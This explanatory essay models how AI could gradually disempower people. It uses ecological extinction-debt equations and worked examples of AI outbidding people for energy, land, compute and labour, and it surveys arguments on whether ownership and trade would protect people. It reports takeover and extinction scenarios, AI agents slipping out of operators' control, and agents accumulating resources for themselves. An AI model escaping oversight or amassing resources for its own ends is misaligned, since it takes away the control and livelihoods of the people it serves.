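Now suppose that habitat is lost steadily instead of suddenly, with *D* rising from zero by 0.2 percentage points per unit of time and reaching the critical 20% at time 100. The population then falls by between 0.002 and 0.003 per unit for nearly the whole period from time 40 to time 170, so its decline doesn't show when *D* passes the critical value. At time 100 the population still occupies 31% of sites, because it has not yet fully responded to the habitat already lost.

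If the destruction stops at time 95, with 19% of the habitat gone, the population settles at 0.25. If it stops at time 105, with 21% gone, the population eventually dies out, but takes about 320 more units to fall to 0.10. The two populations look almost the same when the destruction stops, with about 33% and 30% of sites occupied, and they have been shrinking at the same pace. An observer would have to know *c*, *m* and *a* to tell which one will die out. If the destruction never stops, the population reaches 0.10 at about time 176, with 35% of the habitat gone. Even then, the deadline comes 76 units after the threshold, provided that people could still restore enough habitat that only 10% is missing.

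The population also becomes more vulnerable to disasters long before habitat loss reaches the critical level. In intact habitat, it can lose 85% of its occupied sites to a single disaster and still recover. With 19% of the habitat gone, losing a little over 36% of its occupied sites is fatal, because the Allee threshold has risen from 0.08 to 0.16 while the settled level has dropped to 0.25. A single bad year could therefore drive a population to extinction even if it passes the constant-share test.

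### Which species die out first

*Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* dealt with many species at once and had no Allee effect. Its delay came from competition. Ecologists rank the species from the strongest competitor to the weakest, and a stronger species can take over any site that a weaker one holds. The strongest therefore behaves as if it were alone and follows the first equation above. For the next one down, the equation is

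d*p*₂/d*t* = *c*₂*p*₂(1 − *D* − *p*₁ − *p*₂) − *m*₂*p*₂ − *c*₁*p*₁*p*₂,

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the stronger and weaker species. The last term is the rate at which the stronger species evicts the weaker. Each further species has the same kind of equation, with an eviction term for every competitor above it.

The trade-off that Tilman and colleagues assumed makes *c*₂ larger than *c*₁ in these equations. A grass that puts its growth into roots, for example, might hold its ground well but make few seeds. Suppose both species die out of sites at a rate of 0.1, and the stronger competitor colonizes at a rate of 0.25 and the weaker at 1. In intact habitat, the stronger occupies 60% of sites and the weaker 15%. With half the habitat gone, they occupy 10% and 27.5%. With 60% gone, the stronger has disappeared and the weaker occupies 30%. The slower colonizer is the first to run out of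 ground it can reach, and its decline makes room for the other species. Tilman warned that some species might disappear in this way within 100 years or so, according to Down To Earth's *Doomed to extinction* (1994).

McCarthy, Lindenmayer and Drechsler (1997), in *Extinction debts and risks faced by abundant species*, questioned the trade-off and doubted that good competitors are generally the most abundant species. They pointed to fragmented landscapes where rare species had proved vulnerable.

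Loehle and Li (1996), in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, concluded that the 1994 model fits damage that leaves small, permanently bare patches scattered through a habitat, or that lowers fertility generally, as pollution might. Its assumptions fail in larger fragments such as woodlots, but a debt still arises there as very rare and isolated species die out by chance. When a whole region shrinks but what remains is undisturbed, they expected rapid losses among all types of species, with no debt.

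In a manuscript with the same title, Loehle showed why the arrangement of the destroyed sites matters. In the equations, destroying a share *D* of the sites has the same effect as cutting every species' fertility by that share, because that share of their offspring lands on destroyed sites. This holds only if the destroyed sites are scattered. Loehle took a 100-by-100 grid of cells and destroyed a central 30-by-30 block, 9% of the area. Only the cells along the edge of the block lose offspring to it, and they lose about half, so fertility across the remaining cells falls by 0.66%.

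Delayed extinctions also occur in later models without the trade-off. In *Extinction Debt in Source-Sink Metacommunities*, Mouquet, Matthiessen and colleagues (2011) simulated 20 species in 20 communities. All the species spread equally well, and each survived because it was the best competitor somewhere and sent migrants elsewhere. When the researchers removed four communities at random, species that lost their home community usually died out quickly. Others, which were weaker competitors than the survivors, disappeared later because the removal had upset the balance that let them coexist. The strongest competitors sometimes benefited. Klausmeier also found poor competitors most at risk in a model where species can share a site. In *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt revisited*, Chen, Hui and Lin (2009) added an Allee effect to the model of ranked competitors and found that either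 the best competitor or the best colonizer could die out first, depending on the species' abundance and the strength of the effect.

The order of extinction therefore depends on how the species coexist, and the 1994 order is one of several possibilities.

### From sites to livelihoods

In the single-species model applied to people, a site is an opening in the economy that could support a household, such as a job, a farm or a shop. *p* is the share of these openings that people live from, and *D* is the share that AI has taken, along with their energy, land and customers. Livelihoods fail at the rate *m*. The rate *c* measures how readily existing livelihoods create new ones, as when office workers' wages keep a new café in business.

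Mutual dependence, *a*, measures how much people's livelihoods depend on other people's. A subsistence farm needs few customers, so in a society of such farms *a* would be close to zero, and losing a quarter of the openings would leave most of the others in place. The café needs customers with wages. Kulveit and colleagues describe this dependence without an equation. If AI took a quarter of the openings in an economy of cafés, the rest might not be able to support one another.

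This reading makes committed loss precise, but it is not a forecast. Nobody has measured *a* for an economy, and 0.1 is an illustrative value. The unit of time is arbitrary. With *m* = 0.1, an occupied site lasts ten units on average, so the deadline of 122 units is about twelve site lifetimes. That would be 122 years if a livelihood lasted ten years on average, or 24 years if it lasted two.

Besides increasing *D*, AI might raise *m* by making existing livelihoods fail more often, or lower *c* by making new ones harder to start. Even with no openings taken, the population in the example would cross its threshold if *c* fell by about a quarter or *m* rose by about a third. With 10% of openings taken, a 15% fall in *c* would be enough. The ecological study *Paths to extinction* finds that destroying habitat and degrading it have different consequences for a species even when they reduce its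 total habitat by the same amount. Someone who measured only AI's share of resources could miss a threshold that people had already crossed for other reasons.

Loehle's grid suggests that AI taking the same total share could have very different effects depending on how the losses are distributed. If AI took over one industry or region completely, most of the remaining livelihoods might carry on much as before, like cells far from the destroyed block. If it took the same number of openings spread through every town, each town's businesses would lose some of their customers. Modern supply chains and shared tax systems make distance matter less in an economy than in a grassland, though, so even a concentrated loss might spread.

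The most fragile assumption is that new livelihoods come only from existing ones. Suppose an outside source, such as a public employment scheme, filled 0.3% of the vacant usable openings in each unit of time. With a quarter of openings taken, this would stop the decline at about 0.20 and prevent extinction. Near that level the decline was slow because colonization almost kept up with losses, so a little help is enough to stop it. With half the openings taken, colonization would fall much further short. Even if every self-supporting livelihood were lost, people would not necessarily die out, since they might live on public payments or investment income.

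The single-species equation takes *D* as given. If AI could also take openings that people already hold, the two-species model would fit better, with AI as the stronger competitor. People would then be the weaker competitor, so the 1994 result does not imply that they must go first, even though they are the dominant species today. If AI spread at a rate of 0.25 and both sides lost openings at a rate of 0.1, people would keep a place only if they created new livelihoods at a rate above 0.625, two and a half times as fast as AI spread. Software is cheap to copy, so there is little reason to expect AI to spread more slowly than people, unless shortages of chips, power or buyers hold it back.

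## How AI could outbid people for energy, land, compute and work

In a market economy, AI would get most of its resources through purchases. Someone has to buy the chips and electricity that AI systems run on and the land their data centers occupy, and these usually go to the highest bidder. People could therefore lose resources to AI without anyone breaking a law. Whether this happens depends on who is bidding, whose money they are using, and how much more suppliers can provide when prices rise.

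### Who is bidding

Nearly all AI in 2026 belongs to companies or individuals who decide what it does. When a firm buys electricity to run a chatbot, it competes with households and factories for that electricity, using money from its customers and investors. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, and will probably invest 75% more in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

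Some companies also give an AI agent a budget and let it decide what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues note that firms already leave a small number of choices to automated systems, in areas such as trading and logistics. The scale of spending by AI agents is hard to judge because energy and investment statistics don't list it separately. The company that owns the agent still sets the limit and can take the money back. But if agents kept their earnings and reinvested them, their spending could grow without any person deciding to increase it.

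AI agents have sometimes slipped out of their operators' control in 2026, but nobody has reported one buying enough resources for itself to move prices.

A landowner or a power company gets the same price whoever is buying, but who else gains depends on the buyer. A company's AI produces something for customers and a profit for the owners, whereas an agent that spent all its earnings on more computing power might benefit nobody.

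### A worked example of bidding

In a simple example, the supply of a resource starts at 100 units. People spend a total of 100 on it, out of incomes that never change, and AI buyers spend 25. Total spending of 125 sets the price at 1.25 a unit, so people get 80 units and AI buyers get 20. AI buyers' spending then doubles repeatedly. The table shows how many units people get if supply stays fixed, grows by half, or doubles each time AI buyers' spending doubles.

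| AI buyers' spending | Price per unit (fixed supply) | People's units (fixed supply) | People's units (supply grows by half each time) | People's units (supply doubles each time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 67 | 100 | 133 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 50 | 113 | 200 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 33 | 113 | 267 |
| 400 | 5.00 | 20 | 101 | 320 |
| 800 | 9.00 | 11 | 84 | 356 |
| 1,600 | 17.00 | 6 | 67 | 376 |

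With fixed supply, four doublings of AI spending cut people's share from 80% to 20%, although people earn and spend as much as before. The loss is slow at first. Two doublings before the table begins, when AI buyers would have been spending 6.25, people would have had 94% of the supply.

If supply grows by half each time AI spending doubles, people do better for a while. They have 113 units after two or three doublings, and after five they are still slightly ahead of where they started, but after six they have 67. Anyone who checked in the early years would have correctly concluded that people were gaining. The later fall is predictable but not committed, because it happens only if AI buyers keep increasing their spending. If they stopped at 400, people would keep their 101 units.

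AI buyers don't squeeze people out if supply grows as fast as total spending, because the price then doesn't rise. This is easy at first. To keep people at 80 units, supply has to grow by 20% during the first doubling of AI spending, then by 33%, 50% and 67% during the next three. The required growth per doubling approaches 100% as AI buyers come to account for nearly all the spending.

When AI buyers push up the price of electricity, people who need it will usually spend more on it before they go without, so the loss may show up elsewhere in their budgets. Their incomes might also grow, for instance if they own shares in the AI companies. Higher prices reach people at different times. A tenant pays the new rent when the lease runs out, and a household on a fixed tariff pays the new price when the contract ends. Even if AI buyers' spending stopped growing today, those people would still face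 a committed loss when their leases and contracts ended.

### Energy

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, up 17% from about 415 TWh in 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects about 950 TWh for 2030, close to the 945 TWh it gave a year earlier in *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*. These totals cover AI as well as email, video and everything else data centres do. Electricity use at centres built mainly for AI grew faster, by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

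The IEA estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and will use about 3% in 2030, so nearly all of it still goes to people and other industries. In some places their share is much larger. Data centres already use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity supply, and the largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households.

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that data-centre growth lowered residential electricity prices in the United States between 2015 and 2024. They estimated that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160%, which they estimated cut that customer's rates by 6%.

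New demand can lower the price of electricity because the price has to cover the wires and power stations as well as the fuel. For example, a grid that costs $100 million a year to maintain, sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year and pays 5 cents for the fuel in each one would have to charge 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres buy another billion kilowatt-hours, and serving them adds $40 million a year in equipment, the price falls to 12 cents. It would rise only if the new equipment cost more than $100 million a year. Watten and colleagues think that in recent years the cost of serving new demand was below the existing average almost everywhere.

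Their estimate has weaknesses. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres look as if they had lowered prices. To correct for this, the researchers used the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state, reasoning that it affected where data centres went but did not otherwise affect electricity prices. The statistical link between the highways and the data centres is fairly weak, though they used a test that allows for this. Two of the three researchers also work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities help to fund.

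Other studies of past bills also found little harm. Researchers at Rutgers (2026) called the evidence that data centres had caused large local increases "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude". The consultancy E3 found no sign that Virginia's households had been subsidizing data centres. But it did find rising prices in the auctions where PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, pays power stations to be available when needed. E3 attributed about half of the increase between two recent auctions to growing demand.

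Bills can also lag behind costs. In most states, the Rutgers researchers explain, a utility must document its costs and get a commission's permission before charging customers for them. A cost that a utility has incurred but not yet billed is a small committed loss in the strict sense, because households will pay it even if no one builds another data centre.

Forecasts are less reassuring than the record. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if companies built all 371 data-centre projects announced for Texas by 2030. Demand there now ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts over the summer season, and the new centres would add 33 to 38 gigawatts around the clock. In the main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 a month for a household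 using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase, and charges for new transmission lines account for the rest.

That figure depends heavily on how supply responds. It assumes that companies can build new gas plants only at existing plant sites. If they can also build them beside the data centres, the increase drops to 0.92 cents. With no new power stations or lines, unmet demand would equal 9.5 to 13.4% of the electricity delivered. Unmet demand also depends on location. Without new infrastructure, 5 extra gigawatts of demand at Houston would leave 34.5 gigawatt-hours unmet over the season, while the same demand at Childress, a small town in the Texas Panhandle, would leave more than 500 times as much.

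Developers will probably not build every announced project, but building fewer would not reduce the harm proportionally. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, a quarter of the planned demand still adds 0.67 cents through wholesale prices, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it. Policy also affects who pays. If data centres contributed nothing to the shared cost of transmission, the total increase for households would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64.

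These results are compatible with those of Watten and colleagues, who warn that supply constraints could reverse the effect they found. Their data come from years when the system could add capacity cheaply. Since then, orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch. American households have so far been in the column of the bidding example where supply keeps up, but that may soon change for some of them.

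### Land

Data centres themselves need little land. If they use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, their average draw will be about 108 gigawatts. At a generous 10 square kilometres per gigawatt, their buildings and grounds would cover about 1,100 square kilometres, an area equal to less than 0.01% of the world's roughly 15 million square kilometres of cropland.

Generating the electricity could take much more land. If all of it came from solar farms that each year produced 50 million kilowatt-hours per square kilometre, they would cover 19,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Wales. That is just over 0.1% of the world's cropland, and much of the power will come from other sources or from panels on land that nobody farms. These assumptions are rough, but AI would need a tenth of the world's cropland in 2030 only if they were wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred.

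Continued growth would change this, since nine doublings would raise the share of cropland from 0.13% to more than 60%. Data centres' electricity use is on course to double about every five years, and if land use grew at that pace, nine doublings would take about 45 years. This is not a forecast, but the fixed-supply column fits land better than it fits the other resources.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which farming becomes less profitable, region by region, than covering the fields with solar panels and machinery. Food supplies dwindle, and people no longer have the economic or political power to object. Most of those who are left starve within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture. The scenario illustrates a possibility and includes no data on how likely it is.

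Biofuels are a partial precedent that doesn't involve AI. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites their role in recent famines. Drivers who bought fuel made from crops did not intend to compete with people who ate them, but both were buying crops grown on the same fields, and the drivers had more money. How much biofuels contributed to those food crises is disputed. The case does show that people can be priced out by other people's spending, without a machine acting for itself.

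### Compute

Compute, the processing power that AI runs on, is the scarcest resource now. The IEA reports that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, developed within about six months and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers can use much of the same factory capacity to make ordinary memory for phones and laptops, so consumers might have to pay more or wait longer. But the IEA's evidence is about supplies to chipmakers and doesn't show how much of the cost reaches households.

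Chip shortages should be easier to end than land shortages, since companies can build more chip factories. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect compute to earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long time, and then to become another form of capital. They regard raw materials, such as some rare earth minerals, as the only inputs to compute that cannot be reproduced.

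People need compute less urgently than food or heating, and it matters most to those who earn their living with it. A small design studio that depends on AI tools could go out of business if larger buyers bought up the available compute, even if nobody had automated the studio's work.

### Work

Work differs from energy, land and compute because most people sell it. AI would harm them by offering a cheaper substitute for their labor, which would lower their wages, while its demand for land and energy would raise the price of what they need to buy.

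If AI made labour cheap and land expensive, it would bring back an old pattern. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes land as the scarce resource for most of history. Each extra worker on the same land added less output than the one before, and populations grew until workers earned just enough to survive. Thomas Malthus described this pattern in 1798, as the industrial revolution was beginning to end it. Labour then became the scarce resource, and wages rose alongside a twenty-fold increase in output.

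Some economists have asked whether AI could bring the Malthusian pattern back. If AI could do everything a worker does, firms could add workers as fast as they could produce chips and power stations, and land and energy would again be the limit. People and AI systems would both use resources to multiply, but people need about as much food and space as ever, while the cost of computing keeps falling. People would gain at first, because AI would make many goods cheaper and would mainly use materials that people need little of, such as silicon. As AI systems multiplied, they would start bidding for the land and energy that people need. The human population could then shrink without a famine if enough couples decided they could not afford the housing and education they wanted for their children.

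Competition from AI could lower people's wages while raising the price of land. Suppose an AI system that can replace a worker costs $40,000 a year, and the cost halves every two years. After four years it costs $10,000, and no employer would pay a person more than that for the same work. Anything that AI makes would also be cheaper, so $10,000 might buy plenty of software and clothing. It would buy less housing and food if AI buyers wanted the same land.

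The Malthusian argument assumes that AI can replace all human work and that AI systems accumulate resources for themselves, without human owners. Neither is true in 2026. Korinek and Suh drop the second assumption and examine how wages change as AI advances toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do.

One economic model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks, and fewer remain that only people can do. Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which makes the work only people can do more valuable, but it also pushes them down by crowding people into fewer tasks. Once those tasks can no longer absorb everybody, some people have to do work that machines can do too, and nobody will pay them more than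 the machine costs. Because workers compete for jobs, wages then fall to that level for everyone, including those whose tasks no machine can do.

Korinek and Suh's simulations start with machines able to do 61% of tasks, and their equations then give a wage of about 1.40 in the model's units. If the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) stayed the same, the wage would fall to 1.17 with 70% of tasks automated and 0.62 with 80%. At 82%, with almost a fifth of tasks still needing people, it would be down nearly two-thirds to 0.50. That is what machines earn in the model, and the wage would stay there.

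In fact, investors would add capital as automation advanced, which pushes wages up. The result is a race. If there is always some work too complex for machines, the model has wages rising indefinitely as long as the share of such work shrinks by less than 18% a year, and collapsing if it shrinks faster. The 18% depends on the chosen numbers and is not a measured limit. The simulations include both outcomes:

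| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| The share of tasks only people can do shrinks by 1% a year | Rise by about 2% a year, without end |
| Machines can do all tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do all tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
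| 1% a year, but production also needs a resource in fixed supply | Peak after about 10 years, and reach the machines' level after 25 |

The last scenario links work to land and energy. Korinek and Suh assumed that the owners of a fixed resource, such as minerals, receive 10% of output. The fixed resource limits how much capital is worth adding, so automation eventually outpaces capital growth, even if automation is slow and many hard tasks remain.

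Wages in this model react to automation at once, so a wage collapse leaves little extinction debt. If automation stopped partway, investment would continue and wages would recover, as they do after the burst. With a fixed resource, wages could stay low even after automation stopped, but they would already have fallen. Any delay would have to come from outside the model, for example from people living on savings. The model also has a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so its total income can grow while its wage collapses, whereas many real households have only their labour.

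Society could also choose to keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that with enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines became able to do everything.

### Two routes to absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people could lose access to necessities and so reach absolute disempowerment.

One way is for AI systems to bid prices up beyond what people can afford, as in the bidding example. If AI systems also earned more from a hectare or a kilowatt-hour than people do, the owners of land and energy would have a reason to move them out of human use. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the same danger as a conflict between "two parallel economies on a finite planet". Generous payments to people might not prevent it, because people's income matters less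 in itself than relative to the money rival bidders have. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* warns that if output soared while food stayed scarce, a tiny share of total income would buy very little food.

People could also lose access to goods without being outbid for them. As people's share of spending shrank, firms would find it more profitable to serve AI systems, and might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people depend on. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen gradually and unevenly. They think the goods that need the most physical resources would become expensive first, and some necessities would eventually become unavailable. Films and other things that mainly need thought could meanwhile be abundant, even if people couldn't afford heating.

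Fixed costs explain why this could happen abruptly. A fertilizer plant that costs $50 million a year to keep open can cover that by charging 500,000 farms $100 each. If only 50,000 farms are left, it has to charge each of them $1,000, and some will close, which raises the charge for the rest. This is the electricity example in reverse, and the farms' reliance on one another is a form of the mutual dependence that produces a sharp threshold in the model of occupied sites. American households have gained from data centres because both pay for the same wires, so that benefit would weaken if data centres built their own supply. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, although most operators still prefer a grid connection.

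The decay of supply chains resembles an extinction debt more closely than the price squeeze does. Higher prices hurt people immediately, but pipes, power lines and tractors last for decades, so people could go on using them for years after the firms that made the spare parts had closed. Shortages could then arrive even if AI's share of the economy had stopped growing. This is an inference from how infrastructure ages, and nobody has observed AI causing such a decline.

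Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might become too fast and complex for people to take part in, which would make either problem harder to correct.

### An economy that needs no people

Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues against treating job loss and extinction as separate issues, because the usual case for extinction also starts from AI that does everything better than people. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives numerical estimates for one way that job loss could lead to extinction. He forecasts that people will gradually automate all the industries an economy needs to keep itself going without humans. Such an economy would need mines, power stations, factories and freight, but no farms or hospitals. He thinks that some people would accept being replaced by machines and help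 the process along, and that pollution, resource depletion or war would finally kill everyone.

Critch gave this path a 50% chance, on top of a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die as a result. He counts any extinction that begins with a loss of control only in the 35%, so the two add up to an 85% chance of extinction by 2050. Most of the 50% falls between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He also said that extinction could "become inevitable" well before it was complete. That is a forecast of an extinction debt for humanity, with a relaxation time of roughly ten years.

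These probabilities are personal judgments, not the output of a model or data set. One reader doubted that the slow path would matter, because AI advanced enough to run a whole economy could kill people much faster by other means. Another pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On that view, the hard part is agreeing that the danger is real and what to do about it, and a gradual process would at least leave time for that. A third objection was about how people could protect the industries that serve them once they had no power. Critch conceded that they could not. He thinks people must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive.

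### Human customers and growing supply

One reply to all these arguments is that AI companies can bid for power and land because people pay for AI, either directly or by buying from businesses that use it. If AI made these customers poor, AI companies' revenue would fall, and so would their bids. In the worked example, AI buyers' spending could not keep doubling while people's incomes stayed flat, unless people chose to spend a growing share of their money on AI.

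This seems right as a description of 2026. Even money that does not yet come from customers depends on them. The IEA notes that companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own funds alone and need outside investors, whose willingness to invest depends on the returns they expect. If investors stopped believing that customers would eventually pay, the bidding would slow.

But the reply applies to people on average, and much less to those with the least money. The drivers in the biofuel case were human customers too. The reply also becomes weaker if machines start to buy mainly from other machines. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end point at which almost all economic activity serves AI operations, such as building more computers. An automated mine could sell metal to an automated chip factory, which could sell chips back to the mine. This loop would grow only if whoever controlled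 the profits kept reinvesting them. Today's investors mostly want to spend their profits eventually, but an AI agent with its own budget might never want to.

The other reply is that higher prices attract more supply. Examples are the jump in turbine orders and the lower household cost in Texas when companies can build gas plants beside data centres. But the IEA warns that data centres take less time to build than energy projects, and expects this mismatch to raise prices in some places unless governments and grid operators plan for it. Over a few decades, the supply of electricity and chips could grow many times over. Higher prices cannot create more land, although they can lead farmers to grow more food on each field.

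## Whether owning, trading with and governing AI would protect people

The comparison with ecology leaves out people's ability to own AI, trade with it and govern it, which might keep living standards up even if AI did most of the work. Native plants have no such protections against the grasses that crowd them out. In the constant-share test, a protection works by raising *E*(*s*), the level at which living standards would settle. If these protections kept that level as high as today's, people would have no committed loss.

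### Owning the machines

If people own the AI systems, the profits go to people, however much of the work AI does. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *Machine intelligence and capital*. Nobody can own a worker, but whoever produces a machine can usually own and control it. People as a whole could then live on income from property, as landlords do.

Many households own almost nothing, though, and income that goes to people as a whole may never reach them. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned exceptional returns, partly because they could hire better managers. Trammell notes that concentrated ownership of an asset has little effect on incomes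 unless the asset earns a large share of total income, but AI could lead machines to earn such a share.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would gradually lose ownership of capital even if the transition were peaceful and they owned everything at the start. New technology creates new kinds of capital, such as factories when most wealth was farmland, and owners of the old kind are often slow to invest in the new. Investing in everything is hard because ordinary funds hold established companies, while most growth happens in young ones. Shareholders also have little control over a company because its managers know far more about it. If the managers were AI systems, people could still own the shares long after they had stopped making the decisions. Millidge therefore thinks the practical point of no return might come well before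 people lost legal ownership.

Millidge also expects money to leak to AI agents that work for themselves. Suppose a person rents out computing power to three agents, which could earn $100, $120 and $200 with it. The owner does best by charging each of them $100, so the second and third keep $20 and $100, which they can invest. To collect everything, the owner would have to know what each agent could earn, which nobody knows in a fast-changing economy. Millidge calculates that if even 1% of value leaks in each round of investment, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. At that rate it would halve in 69 rounds. He thinks that newcomers probably took more than half of the value in past transformations.

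People can grow richer even as their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose people start out owning everything, total wealth doubles each round, and half of what their capital earns goes to AI agents. After ten rounds people would be 58 times as rich, but they would own less than 6% of the total. They could buy far more factory goods but perhaps less land, because its price might rise with total wealth, which would have grown about a thousandfold. People who already owned land could refuse to sell, but tenants would have to bid against much richer buyers.

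The leak depends on AI agents having their own money, which the law does not currently allow. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build independent agents instead of obedient ones, though he expects some to appear through mistakes, malice or a slow increase in autonomy. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to be decentralized, with plenty of human ownership and AI systems that check one another. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that owners will give up control voluntarily, because those who insist on approving each step will lose to those who don't.

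One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong argued that people could probably keep most of the capital if they could make AI systems that reliably served their owners, because those systems would manage the owners' money as well as any independent agent managed its own. This seems right, and it means that ownership protects people only as well as they can keep AI loyal. Operators have already lost control of some agents in 2026, so a reliable method of keeping AI loyal is not yet in general use.

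### The English aristocracy

In an interview recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, why ownership would not be a strong protection. Duvenaud answered that before the Industrial Revolution the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet largely missed out on the new wealth. He added that kings began with nearly absolute power and ended up as figureheads. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that people couldn't collect a small rent forever, but thought they would be in a very vulnerable position.

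Millidge uses the same example and explains part of what went wrong for the landowners. They knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus. They did not know what a factory on the same site would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the profit.

The usual reply is that the aristocrats lost influence without becoming poorer. As Duvenaud understands it, they did become slightly poorer. Millidge thinks their descendants probably live no worse than they would have without industry, since they have modern medicine and can travel easily. Neither gives figures. On LessWrong, one reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still rich on average. Another answered that this counts only the few families that remain prominent. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, and few of their descendants can now live on rent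 from land. A third reader asked for statistics on what usually happened to aristocrats. The analogy depends on such statistics, but nobody seems to have collected them.

If the aristocrats stayed comfortable, their history is an example of relative disempowerment. It is weaker evidence about absolute disempowerment, because industry still relied on human workers and customers. Factory owners had good reason to want cheap food, whereas in an economy of machines the fields might be used for solar panels instead. Some aristocrats also lost their property to revolution or land reform, so owning land protected them only while the state enforced their title to it. Duvenaud imagines a similar threat to people living in luxury on an acre of land. Others might come to think it decadent to spend so much land and energy on a few human brains when the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

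### Trading with a better producer

People might not need to own AI if they could earn a living by trading with it. The economic principle of comparative advantage holds that two producers can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a robot and a person can each spend the day on either of two jobs:

| | Boxes packed in a day | Shirts sewn in a day |
|---|---|---|
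| Robot | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 10 | 1 |

For every shirt it sews, the robot packs 5 fewer boxes, while the person packs 10 fewer. So the person should pack and the robot should sew. If they trade 7 boxes for a shirt, the person can pack 10 boxes and get about 1.4 shirts for them, instead of sewing only one. The robot gains too, because it would have had to give up 2 shirts to pack those 10 boxes itself.

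However, the most the person can earn falls as robots get cheaper. A day of human packing saves a tenth of a robot's day, so an employer will pay at most a tenth of the daily price of a robot for it. If robots are scarce and cost $1,000 a day, the person can earn up to $100. If manufacturers keep building robots until the price falls to $50, the person can earn at most $5. Someone who needs $20 a day for food and rent is better off with the $5 than without it, but cannot live on it.

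Scarce land or energy makes the problem worse. Suppose the plot of land that feeds one person could instead hold solar panels that power one robot. The robot packs 100 boxes a day, and its other costs are worth 40 boxes. Its owner can offer the landowner up to 60 boxes a day for the plot, while the person can offer at most 10. Comparative advantage shows only that trading beats not trading, given what each side already owns. A person who owns a farm can stop trading and live off it, but a tenant loses that option when the landlord switches to solar panels.

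Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks AGI could end two centuries of rising wages, and models AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers. In a standard equation for output, if labour receives 60% of output, a hundredfold increase in workers with no extra capital cuts the wage by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage stays the same. But if a tenth of output goes to the owners of a fixed amount of land, the wage falls by about 37% even with that extra capital, unless better technology makes up the difference.

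In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) separates work that growth requires from work that only adds to output. In his model, machines eventually do all the essential work, while people may keep some of the rest. Wages then approach what the compute needed to do a person's work could earn elsewhere. The same limit applies in the robot example, where the person earns only what a tenth of a robot's day is worth. People could still have jobs, but nothing in this limit ties their pay to the price of food.

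The optimistic case relies mostly on the cost of robots. In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one reader argued that AGI could make its own low-skilled workers more cheaply than employers could hire people. Another answered that robots require materials and cannot multiply as fast as software, and that humanoid robots are unlikely to undercut cheap service work. Customers may also prefer people for some jobs, such as serving coffee. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts that people may keep jobs in sport, entertainment and companionship, but compares these workers to horses, which people still keep for pleasure, though in far smaller numbers than before the car. No economic law guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one, or any particular level of pay.

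The cost of robots is a good reason to doubt that wages will collapse soon. It is a weaker reason over several decades, because manufacturers could make robots much cheaper.

### Governments that may no longer need their citizens

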